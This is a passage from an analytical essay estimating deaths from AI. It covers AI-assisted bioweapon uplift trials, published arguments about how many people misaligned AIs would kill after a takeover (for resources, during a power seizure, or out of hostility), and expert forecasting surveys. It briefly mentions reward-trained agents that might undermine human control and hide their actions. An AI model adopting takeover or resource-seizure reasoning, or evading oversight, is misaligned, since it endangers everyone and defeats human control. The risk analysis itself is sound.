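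In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than before. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model scored 58% on the virology test, compared with 22% for the experts and 59% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also asked specialists to try to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a 0, and nobody has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

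The specialists rated most of their own scenarios as largely feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, their plans were rated only marginally feasible. The reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. This fits the laboratory trial and suggests that a trained person may gain more from these models than a novice.

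As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, but it does not treat the model as having crossed the higher one. The biology tests it lists for the model include no hands-on laboratory trial, so the claim that the model could help a novice make a weapon is based on written work, expert ratings and automated scores.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Thezvi agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would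 have led it to decide otherwise. That is a serious gap, because a threshold with no number attached can shift as the models improve without readers being able to tell.

### What the trials leave out

All these tests use proxies. Hong and colleagues split the work into separate tasks, supplied the equipment and materials, and never asked anyone to do the whole sequence. They warn against concluding that participants could set up a working laboratory on their own. An attacker would also have to produce enough of a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it, as Xing's objection to engineered pandemics implies. No ethical trial can include those steps.

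The participants also differed from real attackers. They worked four hours a day for hourly pay, and the rules forbade them to study at home or ask anyone for help. Somebody determined to kill people could spend years on the task and recruit a specialist. But most people who want to kill don't have the well-equipped laboratory and supplied materials that the participants had. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

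A little evidence comes from real users. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. The scientists may not have wanted a weapon, since much legitimate research could contribute to one. Trials of novices don't represent trained scientists like these, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts.

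Results also depend on whether the model's safeguards were on. RAND used public models, which refused some requests, so its result partly reflects those refusals. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and about 90% of participants still reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. A trial without safeguards measures what a model can do, but a forecaster estimating the danger from a product on sale also needs to know how often people get past its safeguards.

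Anthropic now sells two versions of the same underlying model separately. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It makes about 40% fewer biology blocks than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. These measures don't help with models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, are free to download, because users can strip out the protections cheaply.

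Finally, AI models change so fast that by the time a careful trial is published, the leading companies will nearly always have replaced the models it tested. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, four days after participants first got access to Claude Opus 4.1. The results appeared in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November. By then, Anthropic alone had released at least four models more powerful than Opus 4.1.

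### From a test result to an epidemic

Someone still has to use these results to estimate the probability of mass deaths. The most thorough attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI models passed particular tests by early 2026, or if governments and companies added safeguards.

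| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections against users who try to trick models into answering, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. The experts thought the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

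In the table, the experts estimated a slightly lower risk if half of all untrained people could make influenza virus than if a model passed a written test. This is hard to defend, because the first outcome would be far more alarming. The differences between medians are probably too noisy to mean much. A safer reading is that experts expected AI progress of this kind to multiply the risk several times.

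Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to tests that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. There is some logic to concluding that the risk is now 1.5% a year. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI passes the test, must think there is at most a 20% chance that it will pass, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI passes, her estimate should go up.

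Later forecasts did not follow that pattern. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists around the time of the laboratory trial, after o3's success was public. The respondents' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The survey was mostly a different exercise, and its definition of the event was slightly wider because it also counted an outbreak that caused $1 trillion of damage. Still, if the test result alone had justified 1.5%, the median of a panel that answered after it should have been well above 0.3%.

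Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, forecasting 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

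Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size is reasonable for a trial with nine successes.

The panel also said in advance which results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would worry it. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, its median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. These estimates are useful because they depend on results that a real trial could produce. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. But their field had recently underestimated progress in test scores and overestimated progress in laboratory skills, so its past errors don't show whether the new forecasts are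 more likely to be too low or too high.

### What the forecasts imply about larger tolls

The experts' estimates are judgments, and they varied widely. In the second survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or below and another quarter put it at 1% or above, a 200-fold gap that the median doesn't show. The range narrowed considerably when the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers.

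The event also includes accidental releases from laboratories and attacks in which AI plays no part. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% gives 1.2 percentage points, which only approximates the risk that AI adds, because the 0.3% already includes some chance of AI progress. The forecasts cover a single year, and the institute did not ask about later ones. If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%.

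The biggest limit of this evidence is the death toll it covers. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a tenth of the way to a million deaths and less than one eight-thousandth of the way to 10% of humanity. On the curve for past epidemics, a fifth of outbreaks that reach any given size go on to reach ten times that size, which gives a rough idea of the gap.

| Deaths, at least | Share of epidemics above 100,000 | Yearly chance, starting from 0.3% | Yearly chance, starting from 1.5% |
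|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 330 | 1 in 67 |
| 1 million | 20% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 340 |
| 830 million (10%) | 0.17% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 4.15 billion (50%) | 0.05% | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 130,000 |

The bottom two rows are unsuitable as forecasts because the curve comes from natural epidemics before 1945, and a person who wanted to kill as many people as possible would not choose a pathogen at random. A skilled group with a dangerous design could make the largest tolls much more likely than the curve implies. A novice who barely managed to copy a known virus would probably make them less likely, since people may already have immunity or vaccines against it.

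The uplift trials measure whether AI could help more people start an outbreak, so they help with the first row of this table and, less directly, with the second. A claim about 10% or half of humanity depends mainly on how much worse than a natural disease the pathogen could be. That question is closer to Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new weapons and expert users, than to anything a trial of novices measures. To claim that AI could kill a tenth of humanity this way, a forecaster therefore needs evidence that AI can help experts design a pathogen far worse than any nature has produced, and that they could make it work outside a computer.

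## Arguments about how many people would die after an AI takeover

Researchers can test some steps of the pathogen scenario in a laboratory, but they have no similar way to test what would follow an AI takeover. If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, they might kill everyone, most people or hardly anyone, and there is no direct evidence about which they would do.

The closest thing to historical evidence is the share of species that died out when a more capable one arrived. Freitas-Groff's estimates of that share range from zero to 67%, but they leave out population declines, so they can't be used to estimate a death toll.

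Most of the arguments are in online posts and the comments beneath them. Ryan Greenblatt made the fullest numerical estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He calls it "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He thinks people could die because AIs kill them to win or keep power, destroy their surroundings while building industry on an enormous scale, or actively want them dead. On average, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

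Greenblatt leaves out cases where the AIs gained power through deals with people that they then mostly honoured. He counts a person as killed if an AI rewires their brain without consent and so turns them into an extremely different person. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He imagines most deaths happening in the first few years but thinks full extinction could take much longer, so his 25% chance of extinction is too high for a forecast that covers only the next few years.

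### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers only an AI that cared nothing about people either way. He thinks it would kill them for resources. Living things contain energy, and although the rest of the universe contains far more, the AI would gain by harvesting the Earth as well, as long as it got more energy out than it spent. Even if the AI left people's bodies alone, they would die if it enclosed the sun to capture its light, because the Earth would freeze.

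Some people hope that humans would remain useful as trading partners. Soares expects the AI to trade only until it could rearrange their atoms into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after cars were invented, and those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around.

This is a good argument about a completely indifferent AI, and Soares's main critics accept most of it. Greenblatt also thinks everyone would die if the AIs had all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive. Christiano, in a reply to Soares, says that industry would probably ruin the climate well before anyone enclosed the sun. Both disagree with Soares about whether an AI would be that indifferent.

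### The price of sparing people

Sparing people would set an AI back mainly by delaying its spread through space. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so an AI that starts a month later will reach slightly fewer of them. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Christiano puts the share between a trillionth and a billionth.

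Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI cared that much about keeping humans alive, the resources required would hardly ever be reason enough not to. He thinks an AI takeover has "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths, and that Soares hadn't explained why the figure should be nearer 50% than 1%.

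An AI's wish to spare people could come from its own preferences, which its training on human culture might shape. It could also come from trade. Aliens might offer something in exchange for living humans, or the AI might engage in acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, an AI might suspect it is in a simulation whose makers reward AIs for sparing people. When asked in the comments how much of his hope came from each source, Greenblatt guessed 60% trade and 40% kindness.

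Soares doubts both. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something *like* humans. In that case, he expects it to discard the original humans, which he counts as death, and build an improved imitation, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to spare wild animals their suffering.

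A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give up a small share of its resources for them. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a world with humans in it might likewise use each galaxy for something it preferred more. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a small share however rich one is. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

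The kind of caring Greenblatt describes is coherent, and humans do show it. But the small share of resources needed to spare humanity establishes only that a little caring would be enough, not that a misaligned AI would have any. Nobody has built such an AI, and both sides rely mostly on comparisons with people.

### Greenblatt's sum

Greenblatt first estimates whether people would survive the AIs' industrial expansion. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%. Such a motive might not save them if the AI is too impatient to accept a delay, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to the task. He gives these failures about a 20% chance, then lowers it to 15% because he sees a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly. The chance that people survive the expansion is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. He raises this a little because some AIs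 may not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Another 14% of people on average |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | Another 4% chance of many deaths |
| The seizure of power | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 20% of people on average |

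Greenblatt combines the three figures into a 25% chance of extinction. If they are independent, the combined chance is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Adding them gives 24%. The difference doesn't matter at this level of precision.

He then says that about 35% of people would die in the cases without extinction. He doesn't show his calculation, but his other numbers give nearly the same result. In those cases, expansion kills about 16% of people and the seizure of power about 21%. Hostile AIs add perhaps 3%, if they kill three-quarters of people whenever they kill many. A person's chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so 36% die.

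The last step gives the expected fatalities, which are the average share of people killed, weighting each possible outcome by its probability:

25% × 100% + 75% × 35% = 25% + 26% = 51%

Greenblatt rounds this to 50%. It is an average over possible outcomes, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast that about four billion people would die. A 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody dies would give the same average, though neither outcome kills half of humanity. A claim that a takeover would kill half of humanity and spare the rest requires an estimate of the probability of that particular outcome.

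In a comment beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt put about 40% on a takeover killing more than half of all people and 20% on its killing more than 99%, which leaves 20% for tolls in between. This is the closest the debate comes to a probability for a range claim at that level. His estimates have changed, though. In the first version of the comment, he put 50% on more than 99% dying and about 33% on literal extinction. After publishing his notes, he became more pessimistic again and raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to 35%.

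### Deaths while AIs take power

The seizure of power is the part of the estimate most relevant to a catastrophe with survivors. Greenblatt thinks it could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would be more dangerous during a takeover because it would be less able to ensure victory without killing its opponents. Failed attempts by earlier systems could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one would benefit from a pandemic.

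Christiano also considers conflict, above all between AIs, a more important reason for mass death than indifference. Protecting people would delay an AI by a few days. That delay would make almost no difference to society as a whole, but in a war between AIs it could decide which one gets most of the resources. Soares expects little conflict between AIs because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

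Greenblatt puts his figure at 25% rather than higher partly because human coups typically kill a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters answered that coup leaders want people to rule over and need other countries to keep buying their exports, while an AI with robots would need neither. Greenblatt pointed to countries that live on mineral wealth, whose rulers need few of their citizens. He also argued that mass killing can provoke a dangerous response, when an AI could instead build up power over time. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI having any use for people.

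His figure also depends on his view of nuclear war. When a commenter suggested that provoking one might be the quickest way for an AI to take over, Greenblatt replied that a large exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity. He saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more people than the explosions. In Xia and Robock's crop models, described earlier, 80% of people have no food after the largest war. Anyone who trusts those models should put the figure for deaths during a takeover above 25%, at least for takeovers that begin with a nuclear war.

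### Few deaths or nearly all

Levin expects either few deaths or extinction. He gives a 29% chance that AI causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures account for the chance that no takeover happens.

His best argument is that defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths can rise very fast. In a pandemic, for example, treatment keeps most patients alive until the wards overflow. He also thinks people would fight if AIs began to boil the oceans, which would give the AIs a reason to exterminate them. An AI that killed billions by accident would have to care about people enough to avoid wiping them out, but not enough to mind the deaths.

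Levin also compares a takeover with airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. This comparison is weaker, because passengers share one cabin and one impact, while eight billion people live in very different places. The conquest of the Americas also fits his pattern badly, since millions of native people survived after their defences collapsed. Levin could fairly reply that the conquerors wanted labour and an AI might not.

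He also argues that a misaligned superintelligence might never weigh the cost of sparing anyone, even if that cost is measured in billionths. When today's AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and a superintelligence might do the same.

Levin puts expected fatalities at around 89% if a takeover happens. His other numbers reproduce that figure if a takeover means any case in which more than 1% of people die, and if the middle cases average half:

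(29% × 100% + 8% × 50%) ÷ 37% = 89%

On that reading, Levin's estimate includes no takeovers that kill almost nobody, while Greenblatt's includes many. If 10 of the 63 percentage points that Levin gives to death tolls below 1% were takeovers that killed almost nobody, his 89% would drop to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. Part of the gap between their estimates may therefore come from what each counts as a takeover.

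### Which assumptions drive the differences

Two assumptions matter most, and they affect different claims. The table shows the effect of changing one part of Greenblatt's estimate at a time, assuming the three causes are independent.

| Change to Greenblatt's estimate | Extinction | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| His later, gloomier view of industrial expansion | 32% | 57% |
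| Only a 15% chance that AIs care even slightly | 86% | 91% |
| Seizing power kills half of people, not a fifth, when humanity survives | 22% | 68% |

The 15% is the top of a range that one of Greenblatt's readers gave after going through his reasons for optimism one by one. Greenblatt assumes that everyone dies if the AIs have no motive to spare people, so lowering that one number moves the estimate most of the way to Soares's position. The second row is based on the assumption that Greenblatt's revised figure of 25% for something "effectively like extinction" refers to industrial expansion alone.

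In the last row, the chance of extinction stays the same, but expected deaths rise by 18 points. The dispute about whether AIs would care a little about humans therefore mostly concerns extinction, while the dispute about how AIs would take power matters more for a catastrophe with survivors. The second dispute is also easier to study because it depends partly on the effects of nuclear wars and pandemics.

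### Multiplying by the chance of a takeover

These death tolls all assume a takeover, so the expected number of deaths is the toll multiplied by the chance of a takeover. One estimate of that chance is Christiano's 15% over three years, from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. For the same toll, a sceptic who put the chance at 1% over that period would expect one-fifteenth as many deaths.

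| Chance of takeover | Toll after a takeover | Expected deaths, share of humanity | Expected deaths, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% (Greenblatt) | 7.5% | 620 million |
| 15% | 89% (Levin) | 13.4% | 1.1 billion |
| 1% | 50% (Greenblatt) | 0.5% | 42 million |
| 1% | 89% (Levin) | 0.9% | 74 million |

Using Levin's death toll instead of Greenblatt's less than doubles the estimate of deaths from takeover, while using Christiano's probability of takeover instead of the sceptic's multiplies it by 15. Most of the effort to improve the estimate should therefore go into working out whether a takeover will happen.

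That first step is also more open to evidence. Christiano argues that AI systems may take over all of the research that improves AI sometime in the next several months to several years, and that this could lead to superintelligence within about six months. He also argues that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. Researchers can measure how much of the research AI does and look for such behaviour in today's agents, but they can't observe how a superintelligence would treat humanity after a takeover.

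The same multiplication tests whether a person's estimates are consistent. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If he shared Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, and expected extinction by no other route, he would have to put the chance of takeover above 40%. With Levin's figures, where 29 of the 37 points are extinction or close to it, a takeover chance of about 13% would be enough.

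Multiplying in this way assumes that the death toll doesn't depend on how likely or how early the takeover is, which is doubtful. If Greenblatt is right that weaker AIs would have to kill more people to win, a takeover in the next two or three years could be deadlier than a later one. Very impatient AIs would be less likely to spare people, but he thinks they would also be less likely to take over, because they would care less about distant rewards and be readier to accept a deal.

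### Whether the answer should change what people do

Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change anyone's actions much. He counts even the gap between expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people and expecting it to kill 90% as moderate, along with the gap between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction. Christiano made a similar point to Soares, saying that he finds a chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

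They are right when the decision is whether to try to prevent a takeover, provided the chance of one is anywhere near Christiano's estimate. If that chance is 15%, a takeover that kills 25% of people means about 310 million expected deaths, and one that kills 90% means 1.1 billion. No sensible government would ignore the smaller number. Humanity would also lose control of its future in either case, which Greenblatt counts as a great loss even if nobody dies.

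The remark holds less well for the choice between precautions. Greenblatt himself notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without stopping a takeover in the long run. Food stockpiles and pandemic defences are examples. They help much more if most of the deaths come from the fighting than if they come later, when AIs with unchallenged power remake the planet. People who think extinction is far worse than the death of 99% of humanity would also care a lot whether the probability of extinction is 10% or 90%.

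Estimates of how many people would die also matter for honesty. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If the evidence supports roughly even odds of mass death after a takeover, telling people that death is nearly certain would mislead them, just as climate activists would mislead people by saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge. He said he had given limited thought to exotic ways people might survive, but that every plausible future he could see after such a takeover involved something he would call death.

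## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Greenblatt's 50% and Levin's 89% are each one person's judgment. Researchers have also collected estimates from groups, ranging from a handful of forecasters to several hundred experts. The groups' estimates for 2030 vary from 0.01% to 21.5%, largely because the groups were asked about different events.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the biorisk surveys, held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

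Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the deaths within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, which for the tournament included any fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives the median answers. The last row is approximate because it subtracts one median from another.

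| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% die, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| More than 10% die, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% die but not everyone, by 2100 | 9% | 1.75% |

Both groups thought that a catastrophe would probably leave survivors. If AI killed more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' figures imply a 25% chance that everyone would die, and the superforecasters' figures imply 18%. A catastrophe with survivors is therefore three to five times as probable as extinction in the tournament's figures. Levin, who expects either few deaths or nearly all, would put the chance of extinction in such a catastrophe much higher, and considers extinction more probable than a catastrophe with survivors.

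For distant questions, the organisers paid people for predicting other participants' answers, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can only reward agreement with the group, which may be wrong.

### The expert panel LEAP

In June 2025 the same institute began surveying a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions separately.

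The ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The panel gave conditional forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The conditional figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the unconditional ones come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

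| AI kills more than 10% of humanity (experts) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The institute summarizes the effect of rapid progress as a fivefold increase in risk. That matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The experts' 2026 forecast of 0.3% by 2030 is close to the 0.35% the tournament's experts gave in 2022. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison is loose. But the 2022 forecast covered about eight years and the 2026 one covers about four and a half, so a similar total implies a higher estimated risk per year.

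These estimates cover any death toll above a minimum, so an unknown part of each figure is the chance of extinction. They also depend on how catastrophes are attributed to AI, because the panel estimated the chance of one directly caused by AI. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so widespread that it would play a part in almost every possible disaster. Others regarded war and disease as large risks in their own right. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points.

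The ninth survey also included a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that this would happen by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by that year for the experts. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

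Quoting the 62% as a forecast of mass death misreads it, because the event being forecast can be much smaller. A costly software failure that hurt nobody would count, and so would a building collapse that killed 50 people. The school strike in Minab killed more than twice that many, but it would count only under a loose attribution rule. In their forecasts for 2050, the experts rate the smaller event about 31 times as likely as the death of a tenth of humanity.

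Small events are still useful to forecasters because people can observe them. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) makes this point about a newer project that uses AI models as forecasters. On 10 September 2026 the institute collected forecasts from four leading models. Their median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Nearly all of the risk they forecast through 2030 therefore falls after September 2027.

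Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to unusual ones. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their forecasts for 2030 roughly matched the human panel's, but this is weak confirmation because the models learned from much the same public debate as the panel.

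### Samotsvety's forecast of a million deaths

Samotsvety's forecast comes closest to an estimate for a million deaths. In October 2024, six of its members estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Their estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%.

Samotsvety combined the six forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 9.7%. A simple average gives 17%. The published 10% depends a good deal on the method of combining them, because there were only six forecasts and the highest was forty times the lowest.

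One member showed the reasoning behind an estimate. It put a 40% chance on superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance on a million deaths if superintelligence arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

The 70% includes wars fought with AI as well as misuse and takeover. Samotsvety let one event count in several categories, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The group gave war of any kind a 23% chance of killing a million people in a year. Part of the 10% for AI is therefore also counted in other categories, and a forecaster who counted only deaths deliberately caused by an AI system would give a lower figure.

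### The MIT Delphi study

The highest near-term figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This one ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 kinds of risk over five years, assuming governments and companies add no new AI safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

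Some of the press read this as a forecast of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported in its first sentence that the experts saw about a 20% chance, within five years, of AI acquiring the ability to make dangerous weapons or doing damage that "could kill millions". The article gave the study's wider definition further down.

The experts had divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published, covers ten kinds of harm. These are five of them:

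| Kind of harm | What counted as catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Physical | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial | Losses of $100 billion or more |
| Democratic norms | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |
| Privacy | A total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |
| Harmful content | Anything from the breakdown of society to a global loss of truth and trust |

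Experts were instructed to use the most severe level when several kinds of harm were possible. An expert who saw a 20% chance of $100 billion in losses and a 1% chance of a million deaths would have put at least 20 points on "catastrophic", and nobody could recover the 1% from her answer. The 21.5% is therefore an upper limit on her group's average estimate of the chance of a million deaths from that risk, and the actual average could be much lower.

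The other results suggest that the experts often did not have deaths in mind. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from false or misleading information at 12.8%, and from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with practical safeguards in place. Few of them can have meant that misinformation or job losses would kill a million people by 2030.

The financial threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already caused more damage than that each year. The wording covered harm "over the next 5 years" and didn't require the harm to come from a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, whether or not AI was involved, and five years at that rate would total nearly $105 billion.

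Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a "descriptive reference level" for comparing the risks, and small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it. Later in the paper, though, they write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* repeats this. That conclusion holds only if the 10% is a sound estimate of a clearly defined outcome, and their caveats rule this out.

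Adding the 24 figures together would not give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped design a biological weapon would fit at least two of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that combined chance.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.35% by 2030; 12% by 2100 |
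| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 0.01% by 2030; 2.13% by 2100 |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 3%; 0.38%, by 2100 |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | 6 forecasters | AI directly kills more than a million people in one year | 10% within ten years |
| MIT Delphi, 2025 | 272 experts, each rating some of the risks | Any of ten kinds of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% by 2030 |
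| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.08% by 2030; 2% by 2100 |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | AI experts | The same | 1% by 2030; 10% by 2100 |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Institute's AI forecasters, 2026 | 4 AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030; 12.3% by 2100 |

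None of these forecasts gives the chance that AI kills at least half of humanity. The tournament's figures put that chance between the chance of extinction and the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity, which the experts estimated at 3% and 12% by 2100.

Other surveys do not estimate how many people AI could kill. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could hold that view because they expect extinction or because they fear for people's jobs.

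### Converting one threshold into another

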